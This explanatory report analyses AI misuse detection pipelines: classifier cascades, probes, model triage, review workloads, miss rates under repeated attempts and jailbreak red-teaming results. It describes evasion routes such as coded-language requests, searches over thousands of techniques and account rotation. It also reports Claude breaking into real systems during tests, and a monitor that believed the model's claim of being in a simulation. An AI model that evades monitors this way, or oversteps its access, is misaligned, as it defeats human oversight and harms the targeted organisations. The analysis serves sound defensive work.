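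3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

Both stages evaluate the answer together with the prompt. An earlier version used a classifier that checked only the answer, and attackers got past it by asking for answers in coded language that looked harmless without the prompt. Keeping the probe's score in the final decision also helps, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

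Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The last column applies their refusal rates to ten million requests a day:

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Share of traffic refused | Refusals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 3,600 |
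| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5,000 |

They emphasise that the refusal rate fell to 0.05% from the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system. A rate of 0.38% would mean 38,000 refusals a day. But they measured the previous generation's rate at 0.073%, and the drop from that is only about a third. The cascade with a probe also refuses more than the cascade without one. The clearest advantage of the cascade with a probe is that it needs about 40 times less computation than the single classifier.

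These are flag rates for automatic refusals, not human reviews. If the invented service sent 5,000 such refusals a day to reviewers at 3 minutes each, the reviews would take 250 hours a day. The rates also include real attacks, so they don't show how many of the refusals are mistakes.

### Cascades at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's first stage for biological risks is a fast classifier that checks only whether content is related to biology, according to OpenAI's description, which Cunningham and colleagues quote. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then checks the biology-related conversations. Anthropic's first stage instead screens for jailbreak attempts.

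A topic is probably easier to recognise than an intention, so a topic filter may miss fewer attacks that openly discuss biology. But it also escalates every student's homework question on the subject. If 2% of the invented service's requests were about biology, the second tier would have to check 200,000 a day. The filter may also miss disguised requests that replace technical terms with innocent ones.

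Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes at Google DeepMind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and sends only those in between to a language model. When it sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model made the results worse.

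The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. The ranking also depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alert on an ordinary prompt ten times the weight of a missed attack and 25 times the weight of a false alert on a harmless security question.

Their separate results for the probe and for Flash show why neither could feed a human queue directly:

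| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that a language model had rewritten, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

At ten million ordinary requests a day, 0.7% is 70,000 false alerts and 0.3% is 30,000.

A weak first stage can let attacks through a cascade, because later stages never check what it passes. One probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long ones, and a probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99%. The probe they selected, which looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text, missed 3%. These results informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini, but they come from test sets and don't show how much live traffic those probes flag.

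### When escalation doesn't help

Mayoral-Vilches, in a test for the security company Alias Robotics, used a model that can either give a quick score or write out an answer. The test used 2,210 jailbreak-style requests, 210 of them harmless. In the cascade, the model gave a quick score first and wrote an answer only when that score was between 0.3 and 0.7.

| | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
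|---|---|---|
| Quick score, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Quick score, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 14.8% |
| Written answer to every request | 96.6% | 14.3% |

The cascade produced more detections and more false alerts than the quick score at a threshold of 0.3. The increase comes from requests that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, which the cascade flagged without a written answer. Escalation can't have caused it, because the quick score already flagged every request between 0.3 and 0.7, so the written answers could only clear some of those alerts.

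Compared with the quick score at 0.2, the cascade cleared about 3 of 34 false alerts but lost about 22 of 1,910 detected attacks. Writing an answer to every request did better on both measures, but the cascade needed written answers for only about a third of requests. Mayoral-Vilches found that combining two methods works best when they make different mistakes. In a test on reviewing Java code, the cascade reached 90.2% balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on vulnerable and safe code. The quick score alone reached 84.1% and written answers 88.8%, though the cascade's gain over written answers could be due to chance.

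### Grouping alerts into cases

Reviewers can also judge several alerts from one account together. Suppose the example service's 10,000 false alerts come from 2,500 accounts, four from each. If a reviewer needs 3 minutes to judge one alert alone but 5 minutes to judge four related alerts together, grouping them cuts the time spent on false alerts from 500 hours to about 208.

Computer-security alerts can be much more repetitive. Mayoral-Vilches took 1.59 million alerts from a public collection and merged those that shared a host, a signature and a five-minute period. This left 47,064 groups, averaging about 34 alerts each.

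Grouping alerts by account keeps every alert, but a reviewer who reads three out of forty and closes the case has dismissed the other 37 unread. The risk is greater when a company serves all its customers through one account, because an attacker's alerts can go unread among the other customers' harmless ones. If an attacker uses many accounts, the alerts appear as unrelated cases with one alert each. Grouping by payment method or network address could connect those cases, but would also merge unrelated people who share an office network.

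An operator can cut the load further by opening a case only after a second alert, but this misses every attacker who sends only one request. If the detector misses each malicious request independently 10% of the time, an attacker who sends two requests triggers both alerts 81% of the time, and one who sends three triggers at least two alerts 97% of the time. The rule therefore works better against persistent attackers than against those who need only one answer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Same Attack, Different Judge* that attackers can fill a review queue with harmless traffic.

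### Suppressing known harmless patterns

A suppression rule automatically closes alerts that match a pattern reviewers have repeatedly judged harmless. At the supercomputing centre in Illinois, rules for two causes, external security tests and logging notices, could have removed about 37% of the alerts.

Suppose one customer of the invented service has a template for summarising chemistry papers that causes 2,000 false alerts a day. A suppression rule would save 100 reviewer hours a day. If reviewers have read 2,000 of these alerts without finding an attack, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the share that are attacks, which still allows up to three attacks a day. To lower the bound to one attack every five days, they would have to read 30,000 alerts, or 15 days' worth, without finding an attack. The bound holds only while the customer's traffic stays the same.

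A suppression rule can become dangerous when circumstances change, for example if someone steals the customer's credentials or the customer lets the public enter text into the template. The operator can limit the damage by restricting each rule to one customer, template and detector, and giving it an expiry date. The operator should also keep counting the suppressed alerts, because a sudden rise suggests the rule now covers something new.

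### Triage by a language model

A language model can take over part of a reviewer's work by reading each alert, looking up context such as the account's history, and closing the alerts it classifies as harmless. People review the rest.

Independent evidence from security teams that use such models is scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of 87 studies, found that most used public benchmarks and only nine used real alert data from security teams or an operational deployment. Two of the nine tested language-model tools, and the survey rates both as weaker evidence. One is Microsoft's own randomised trial of its Security Copilot, and the other is a preprint by Singh and colleagues reporting a field study at a single organisation.

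In the benchmark *SIR-Bench* (2026), a triage agent kept 97.1% of 475 true alerts and dismissed 73.4% of 319 false ones. It dismissed 83% of false alerts about misconfigured systems but only 61% of those about password guessing. The study suggests that experienced analysts under time pressure keep 85% to 90% of true alerts and dismiss 70% to 80% of false ones. The analyst figures come from operational data on other cases, so they don't show that the agent is better than people.

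The models did better in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which used two public datasets. On one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept all 50 true alerts and cleared 46 of 50 false ones. But with only 50 true alerts in the test, the share of true alerts lost could be as high as 6% by the rule of three.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reported much worse results in two-day test runs with legitimate surprises, such as a new service, a reorganisation or a holiday. For each alert, the model read up to 25 events and information about the people and devices involved. It cut false alerts from 32.7 a day to about 3, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included part of an attack. That left 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no alert and lowered the share of all attacks detected from 53% to 30–37%.

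Applied to the invented service, these rates would give:

| Source of the rates | False alerts removed | True alerts lost | Cases a day | Reviewer hours | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SIR-Bench* | 73% | 3% | 2,747 | 137 | 13 |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | 92% | 0% | 890 | 45 | 10 |
| *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* | 90% | 36–53% | about 1,050 | 53 | 42–57 |

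The models in these studies judged alerts about computer networks, so the rates may not carry over to chatbot conversations. But the table shows that two triage models can save similar amounts of work and still differ greatly in how many attacks they miss. A vendor that advertises only the share of alerts its product closes omits the number of attacks it misses, which is more important.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared six approaches on the same 1,247 alerts and found that models often dismissed attacks after investigations that had retrieved no records. An empty search result is weak evidence that an alert is harmless, because the model may have searched in the wrong place. The study's own system, AIDA, made an average of 4.3 lookups per alert and always found at least one record before reaching a final decision on an attack, but it still missed seven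 attacks. An operator could go further by letting a model close an alert only when it finds a specific harmless explanation and sending all other alerts to a person.

### Misses that nobody sees

A triage model can shorten the queue and raise precision even while it closes true alerts, which no reviewer then opens. Suppose the second detector in the running example kept only half of the true alerts instead of 95%. Reviewers would get 45 attacks and 500 false alerts, a precision of 8%, which is still about nine times higher than without triage. They could not tell from their queue that the service was missing another 40 attacks a day. The error can also spread if the developer later trains a detector on the triage decisions, because the closed attacks then count as examples of harmless traffic.

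Checking a random sample of closed alerts works as poorly as it does for reviewers' dismissals. With the original 95% rates, reading 500 closed alerts a day would take 25 hours of work, nearly as long as reviewing the actual queue, and would find one attack about every four days.

Test cases with known answers again work better. Inserting about 460 known attacks before the triage stage would be enough to measure a 5% loss to within two percentage points. Because software makes the triage decisions, the service can remove the test cases before they reach reviewers. The measurement depends on the quality of the test cases, and triage may perform differently on this year's attacks than on last year's jailbreaks.

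### Reviewing only a sample

If reviewers read a random tenth of the 10,090 alerts, the work falls to about 50 hours a day, but they see only about 9 of the 90 flagged attacks, and missed attacks rise from 10 to about 91. Random sampling doesn't make reviewers more efficient, because it cuts work and detections by the same proportion.

Random sampling works better when one attacker causes many alerts. If reviewers read a random 10% of alerts, the chance that they read at least one of an attacker's 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. For an attacker with one alert, the chance is 10%. A random sample also gives an unbiased estimate of precision, which the operator can't get by reviewing only alerts that look suspicious.

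An operator can combine the two by reading all of the highest-scoring alerts and a random share of the others. Suppose the top tenth of alerts contains 60 of the 90 attacks. Reviewers read all 1,009 of these alerts and 5% of the remaining 9,081, or about 1,463 cases in 73 hours. They see an average of 61.5 attacks a day. Each attack in the 5% sample represents 20, so after a few weeks the operator can estimate how many attacks remain among the unread alerts.

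A ranking needs testing before it decides which alerts people review, because a poor one can miss more attacks than random selection. In Mayoral-Vilches's collection of 47,064 alert groups, there was time to review about a quarter. When the model's quick score chose the groups, reviewers would have seen 6.0% of those that contained labelled attack events. A random quarter would have included about 25%, and choosing the groups with the most alerts included 42.4%.

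The model was given only each alert's signature and a rough count of the alerts, so this result doesn't show that language models are bad at ranking in general. Counting also favours noisy attacks and would probably do badly against a careful attacker. But an operator who adopted the model's ranking without comparing it with other methods would have done much worse than with a random ranking.

### Acting without a reviewer

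If the invented service automatically refuses all 10,090 requests flagged each day, it blocks the 90 attacks without delay or review, but it also refuses 10,000 harmless requests. Reviewers still have to handle appeals from users. If 2% of the wrongly refused requests are appealed and each appeal takes 3 minutes, this work takes 10 hours a day.

A false alert does less harm when the system's response is milder. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes training the model to give "safe-completions", which leave out dangerous detail without necessarily refusing the whole request. The training focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on guessing the user's intent. OpenAI reports that this improved safety, especially for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. A biology student might get a general explanation where a stricter system would have refused.

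Automatically refusing a request doesn't stop the attacker from trying again. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes an earlier OpenAI monitor for the models o3 and o4-mini, which blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests. The tests didn't include users who reworded a blocked prompt, and OpenAI still relied on people to deal with such users. The workload for those people also depends on how many harmless prompts the monitor flags, which the 98.7% figure doesn't measure.

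The service can therefore refuse single requests automatically and have people review only accounts with repeated refusals. In the earlier example of a million harmless accounts each sending ten requests a day, only about 45 would get two or more false alerts in a day if the errors were independent, and reviewing them would take a little over two hours. The real number would be higher because false alerts tend to cluster on the same accounts. An attacker who gives up after one refusal, or switches to a new account each time, would never reach a reviewer.

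## How do AI companies get from automatic flags to human review?

Anthropic monitors its Claude models with several of these methods at once: automatic refusals, a check on each conversation that uses little compute, grouping by account, and a ranked queue for human reviewers. It has described the automatic steps in some detail but has published far less about how many cases people read.

### A safety check after each answer

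Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. It works as follows:

1. Claude answers the user.
2. The system adds a short instruction that asks Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude writes a brief assessment: whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it. One sentence explains the judgement.
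4. The system stores the assessment for monitoring and doesn't show it to the user.

Having Claude check a conversation itself takes little extra computation. Claude has just processed the whole conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory, so it only has to read the instruction and write a few more words. This adds less than 2% to the computation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). A separate safety model that rereads everything can use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

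Claude learned to write these assessments from examples that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced based on the full safety rules. A second round of training rewarded Claude for, among other things, giving priority scores close to Mythos Preview's. These scores help decide whether a person sees a case, so any systematic mistake in Mythos Preview's scoring could also affect which cases people review.

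Business Today explains that self-assessment only flags conversations for investigation, while other safeguards stop harmful requests in real time. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment did poorly as a blocker in tests, where attackers still succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 79% without it. An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request, but one who gets a normal answer doesn't know that the system has flagged the conversation.

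### What is the 1% a share of?

Self-assessment on the model Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger, more expensive classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues report both results "at a 1% false-positive rate", but their summary doesn't define that rate's denominator.

Researchers normally compare models by setting each one's threshold so that it flags the same share of harmless examples. In one comparison, researchers tested four models of different sizes at the same 1% rate, most likely measured over all conversations that the stronger classifier considered harmless. The share of harmful conversations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest.

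On that reading, ten million harmless conversations a day would produce 100,000 false alerts. Reviewing them at 3 minutes each would take 5,000 hours a day, the work of about 1,170 employees before allowing for leave. If there were also 100 attacks and the system caught 78 of them, fewer than one alert in a thousand would be real. People could not read all of these alerts, and too few would be real to justify the effort.

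If the 1% were instead the share of alerts that are wrong, those 78 true alerts would come with about one false alert. The false-alert counts under the two readings differ by a factor of 100,000, so the percentage alone is not enough to plan staffing.

The 1% probably applies to whole conversations, since the other two figures do. If it applied to single assessments, the rate per conversation would be higher, because Claude makes a new assessment after each answer.

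Both the 78% and the 1% measure agreement with another classifier. If self-assessment flags a real attack that the stronger classifier didn't flag, it counts as a false positive. This may well happen, since Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. An attack that neither system flags doesn't count as a miss. Suppose the stronger classifier finds 90% of harmful conversations. Self-assessment's true detection rate could then be from 70%, if it catches none of the other 10%, to 80%, if it catches all of them.

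### From the alert to a person

Each night the system groups the alerts by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority alerts in one day go to Anthropic's safety team, according to 凤凰网. This can shrink the queue enormously. Take a million harmless accounts that each have ten conversations a day, with independent errors:

| Rule for opening a case | Harmless accounts reviewed per day |
|---|---|
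| Any alert | about 96,000 |
| Two alerts in a day | about 4,300 |
| Two high-priority alerts, if a tenth of false alerts are high-priority | about 45 |

The last row represents a little over two hours of work. The account and conversation counts and the share of high-priority alerts are invented, and clustered errors would make the real queue longer. But the calculation shows how a detector that wrongly flags 1% of conversations can still produce a queue short enough for a small team to review.

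Grouping alerts also saves review time when the alerts are real. In one investigation, Anthropic found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer. Reviewing each one separately for 3 minutes would have taken more than 5,000 hours. Anthropic submitted evidence to the US clearing house NCMEC.

Some of Anthropic's business customers review flagged conversations themselves. In November 2026 the company opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as a way for customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't keep to spot misuse spread across many requests. When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" with the type of harm and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team then reads the transcripts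 and reports back (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*).

Having customers review flagged cases moves the work to people who may know, for example, that a colleague had permission to run a security test. But Anthropic receives only metadata, not the conversations, so it can't check whether a customer was right to dismiss a case.

### A scan of 133 million contractor exchanges

A review queue can also be empty because the system isn't sending anything to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no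 alerts from these platforms reached reviewers.

About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message they had sent:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Exchanges in the affected period | about 133 million |
| Transcripts flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| … of which from Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| … of which from contractors' deliberate attempts to break the safeguards (red-teaming) | 378 |
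| … of which everything else | 62 |
| Transcripts that staff read | 92 (all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts at random) |

If each transcript contained one exchange, the model flagged about one exchange in 111,000. Staff then read 8% of the flagged transcripts. At 3 minutes each, this would take less than five hours. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

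The result is fairly strong for the 62 transcripts, because staff read every one, but weaker for the 378 red-teaming transcripts. By the rule of three, finding no misuse in a random sample of 30 still allows for misuse in up to about 10% of the group, or nearly 40 transcripts. A threat actor could have hidden in this group, since Anthropic thinks one could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors before April 2026.

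None of the 92 transcripts tells us what Sonnet 5 missed, because it had flagged all of them. The final count would be zero if nobody misused the platforms, and also if the model overlooked everyone who did. To tell these apart, one needs the detection rate. If each case of misuse has the same independent chance of being found, a scan that finds none can rule out only so many, at the usual 95% level:

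| Share of misuse cases the scan detects | Cases that could still exist after it finds none |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

If the scan has a good detection rate, extensive misuse is unlikely, even though people read only 92 transcripts. The red-teaming transcripts could help measure that rate because they contain deliberate attacks. Anthropic would need to divide the number flagged by the number that should have been flagged, but the funnel includes only the number flagged. Even with both numbers, the rate might not apply to a contractor trying to avoid attention.

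Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. It also concluded that other undiscovered gaps like this one are now more likely. That seems right, since a scan of the contractor platforms can't detect a broken connection elsewhere.

### A scan of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's second large scan looked for misbehaviour by its own models. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude had broken into real companies' systems because a configuration error left it connected to the internet. An Anthropic assessment describes three rounds of searching.

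In the first round, an AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Staff noticed these in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a second scan found a fourth incident, from January.

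Anthropic then widened the search:

1. It collected about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security.
2. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
3. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.
4. The review found the four known incidents again, and no others of similar or worse severity.

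Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at 3 minutes each would have taken one human reviewer 460,000 hours, or about 295 working years. Some would have needed far more than 3 minutes, because each run in the four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The scan found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. But four incidents make a small test, since a scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The test was also easier than a search for unknown incidents, because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan.

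The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which can be wrong. The first search overlooked a whole set of transcripts for a single reason, so it was certain to miss any incident in that set, however well the agent judged the rest. In the wider scan, an incident that left none of the expected signs of internet access would never have reached Claude.

Claude can also misjudge a transcript it does receive. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the most serious of the incidents because the monitor treated the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation as true. The large scan did find this incident, but the test shows that a second model may accept the first one's mistaken account.

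In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi uses the original incidents to question Anthropic's claim that its routine monitoring would probably reveal a badly misbehaving model. Anthropic noticed the incidents only when it carried out a large retrospective review, which followed similar events at OpenAI. The criticism is fair for the monitoring in place at the time. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but it tested them on incidents it already knew about.

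### Bans and appeals

Most of the published counts concern the end of the process. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic gives these figures for January to June 2026:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 42,000 |
| Reports to NCMEC | 15,079 |

The hub gives no figures for alerts, cases a person reviewed, or reports to police, and it doesn't separate automatic bans from those a person decided. There were about 63,000 bans a day. Reviewing them at 3 minutes each would take about 3,150 hours, so software probably made most of these decisions. Reviewing the 2,200 appeals a day at the same rate would take about 110 hours, which is more manageable.

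Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed, but only 0.4% of all bans. Neither figure is the share of bans that were mistaken, because many wrongly banned users may not appeal, and users who appeal are probably more likely to be innocent than the average banned user. If the 11% rate applied to all bans, about 1.2 million accounts would have been banned by mistake, nearly 30 times the number restored.

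Calculating a false-positive rate would also require the number of harmless accounts, which the hub doesn't give. The number of bans isn't a count of attacks, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, including use from countries where it doesn't offer its service.

The hub separates reports to NCMEC by detection method, which makes them easier to interpret. Of the 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known abuse images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. The number of reports can still be much smaller than the number of violations. One customer had over 100,000 violations, more than the total number of reports across all of Anthropic's users in six months.

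Investigations by specialists are much rarer than bans. A 30-day review found about 35 separate cases of worrying biological research, or just over one a day, according to *Anthropic cảnh báo nguy cơ AI bị lợi dụng*, an article about a company report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. Anthropic blocked the accounts but couldn't always tell whether the user meant harm. The company's report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), presents its case studies as the most notable and novel activity Anthropic found, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like or how common it is.

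### When a reviewer considers calling the police

A case can also go wrong after a person has read it. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the ChatGPT account of someone who, in February 2026, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said it had considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It later loosened its criteria and said it would report the same account under the new ones.

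The detector had flagged the account and the company had recognised a violation, so a better classifier or a shorter queue would not have changed the outcome. The decision depended on a second threshold, applied by people. The base rate for that threshold is even lower, because very few of the many users who write about violence go on to commit it.

Suppose reviewers at a large service see 10,000 accounts a year with violent content, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. If the reviewers report eight of those ten and 5% of the others, the police receive about 508 reports, about 500 of them on people who would not have hurt anyone. Reporting only 1% of the others would cut the wrongful reports to about 100, but the reviewers would probably miss more of the ten attackers. A wrongful report can bring armed officers to an innocent person's home, which is a far more serious mistake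 than refusing a harmless request.

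## What does a miss rate mean when attackers can try again?

The invented service's detector has a miss rate m of 10%, so it lets through 10 of the day's 100 attacks. That rate describes single requests. An attacker who gets a refusal can send another request, so m doesn't show how many attackers eventually get an answer.

### Twenty attempts

If each attempt has an independent chance m of getting past the detector, say 10%, then the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − m)^n. The chance that none raises an alert is m^n.

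| Attempts | At least one gets through | No attempt raises an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 20 | 88% | practically zero |

At a 10% miss rate, 20 attempts produce two misses and 18 alerts on average. If the detector only blocks requests, the alerts just delay the attacker, who needs only one miss to succeed. If an alert can lead the operator to close the account, the attacker risks losing it with each further attempt.

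Suppose the service closes an account at its r-th alert. The attacker then gets at least one request through with probability 1 − (1 − m)^r, however many attempts they had planned. This probability is 10% if the service closes the account at the first alert and 27% if it waits for the third. But in the earlier example of a million accounts, about 259,000 harmless ones get at least one false alert in a month, so the service can't close accounts at the first alert without checking them.

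Checking alerts takes time, and an attacker can keep trying in the meantime. With the 37-hour backlog caused by having too few reviewers, an attacker who sends one request a minute makes about 2,200 attempts before anyone opens the first alert. If a well-staffed team moves the case to the front of its queue, the attacker makes about three attempts.

### Methods that keep working

Attempts are rarely independent, because a method that works once often works again. An m of 10% could also mean that one method in ten always gets through and the other nine never do. The consequences are quite different:

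| | Independent attempts | Each method always or never works |
|---|---|---|
| One method, 20 attempts: at least one gets through | 88% | 10% |
| 20 different methods, one attempt each: at least one gets through | 88% | 88% |
| One method, three attempts: no alert | 0.1% | 10% |
| The same method gets through again after one success | 10% | 100% |

Real detectors lie between the two columns. The closer a detector is to the second, the less its operator can count on repeated attempts to expose an attacker. An attacker who has found a working method, or got one from someone else, may never trigger an alert.

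The difference is largest for attackers who need several answers. Suppose a project requires answers to at least six of eight questions, and the attacker asks each question once. The chance of success is about 0.002% if the attempts are independent, but 10% if the attacker uses a method that works on every question or on none. Even with independent attempts, trying each question 20 times raises the chance of success from 0.002% to 94%.

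Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes an AI lab that searched for ways past Claude's safeguards. The lab wanted to extract Claude's reasoning, the text the model produces while working out an answer, and train its own model on it. It sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. The safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the lab then used those in a larger campaign. Even if only one technique in a thousand had worked, 12,000 tests would have found about 12 that did. The search produced thousands of rejections, so the best chance to stop the larger campaign was probably during the search.

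### New accounts

Closing an account stops an attacker only if they can't open another. An attacker who opens a new account after every ban still gets one try per account, even if each is closed at its first alert. One operator in Bangladesh, who used Claude to mass-produce fake political news, rotated through 29 accounts. At a miss rate of m = 10%, one try on each of 29 accounts would give an attacker a 95% chance of getting at least one past the detector.

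Some attackers return quickly after a ban. Anthropic attributes one campaign to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who had a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In another case, the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude was back within days of a ban.

A service operator therefore needs to count alerts per attacker, which requires recognising when several accounts belong to the same one. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one, and can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse. Both measures make it harder for an attacker to try again with a new account.

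### Fixed test sets

All these calculations need a value for m. The usual way to get one is to run the detector on a collection of known attacks and count how many it flags. This takes little effort, and developers can repeat it after every change.

Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their best probe, a low-compute detector that uses the model's activations, let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed.

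That number is the closest Cunningham and colleagues give to a miss rate, but a determined attacker would probably get past the probe more often, because the people who wrote those exchanges weren't adapting to it. The test also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't cover longer ones. When they combined the probe with other classifiers, they chose the weights that did best on the same test set, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new attacks.

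The result also depends on how testers choose the attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested the safeguards of several companies' models for the research organisation FAR.AI. They collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker picked another 500. A combination counted as "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five subject areas.

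| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert choices |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

For the same model, the share of combinations that work is 12 to 26 times higher when an expert chooses them. A miss rate depends on the attacks used to measure it, just as a false-positive rate depends on the traffic.

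If a test finds no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still work, by the rule of three. With more than 100 million combinations, that could mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because these were too resource-intensive to run at this scale, and they state that passing their test doesn't guarantee security.

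Automatic graders can also misjudge whether an attack worked. Timm and colleagues compared theirs with human judgements of 600 responses and found that it counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those errors were spread evenly, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, below the 75% threshold.

Attackers can also choose which model to attack. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu gave up on extracting cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Some attackers may therefore respond to a low miss rate on one model by switching to another.

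### Paying people to break in

In adaptive red-teaming, people attack the live system, see what it blocks and change their approach. Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight questions about weapons of mass destruction and offered up to $35,000 for a general method of getting them answered. They called a method a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

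| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with a probe (production) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. The one person who found a high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours. Nobody found a method that answered all eight questions in that much detail.

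This is good evidence that the production system is hard to break, since skilled people with a financial incentive mostly failed. It is weaker evidence that the system is harder to break than its predecessors. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, that chance would be about 50%, so the table gives hardly any reason to rank the production system above the cascade.

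Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test conditions for the two cascades. They gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, replaced half of the eight target questions, and shifted the rewards towards more general methods. The sample questions and the new rewards would both tend to make discoveries more likely, so the comparison with the older systems may understate the improvement.

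Whether a search for jailbreaks fails depends partly on who is searching. Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that got answers to all eight questions past the cascade of two classifiers. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

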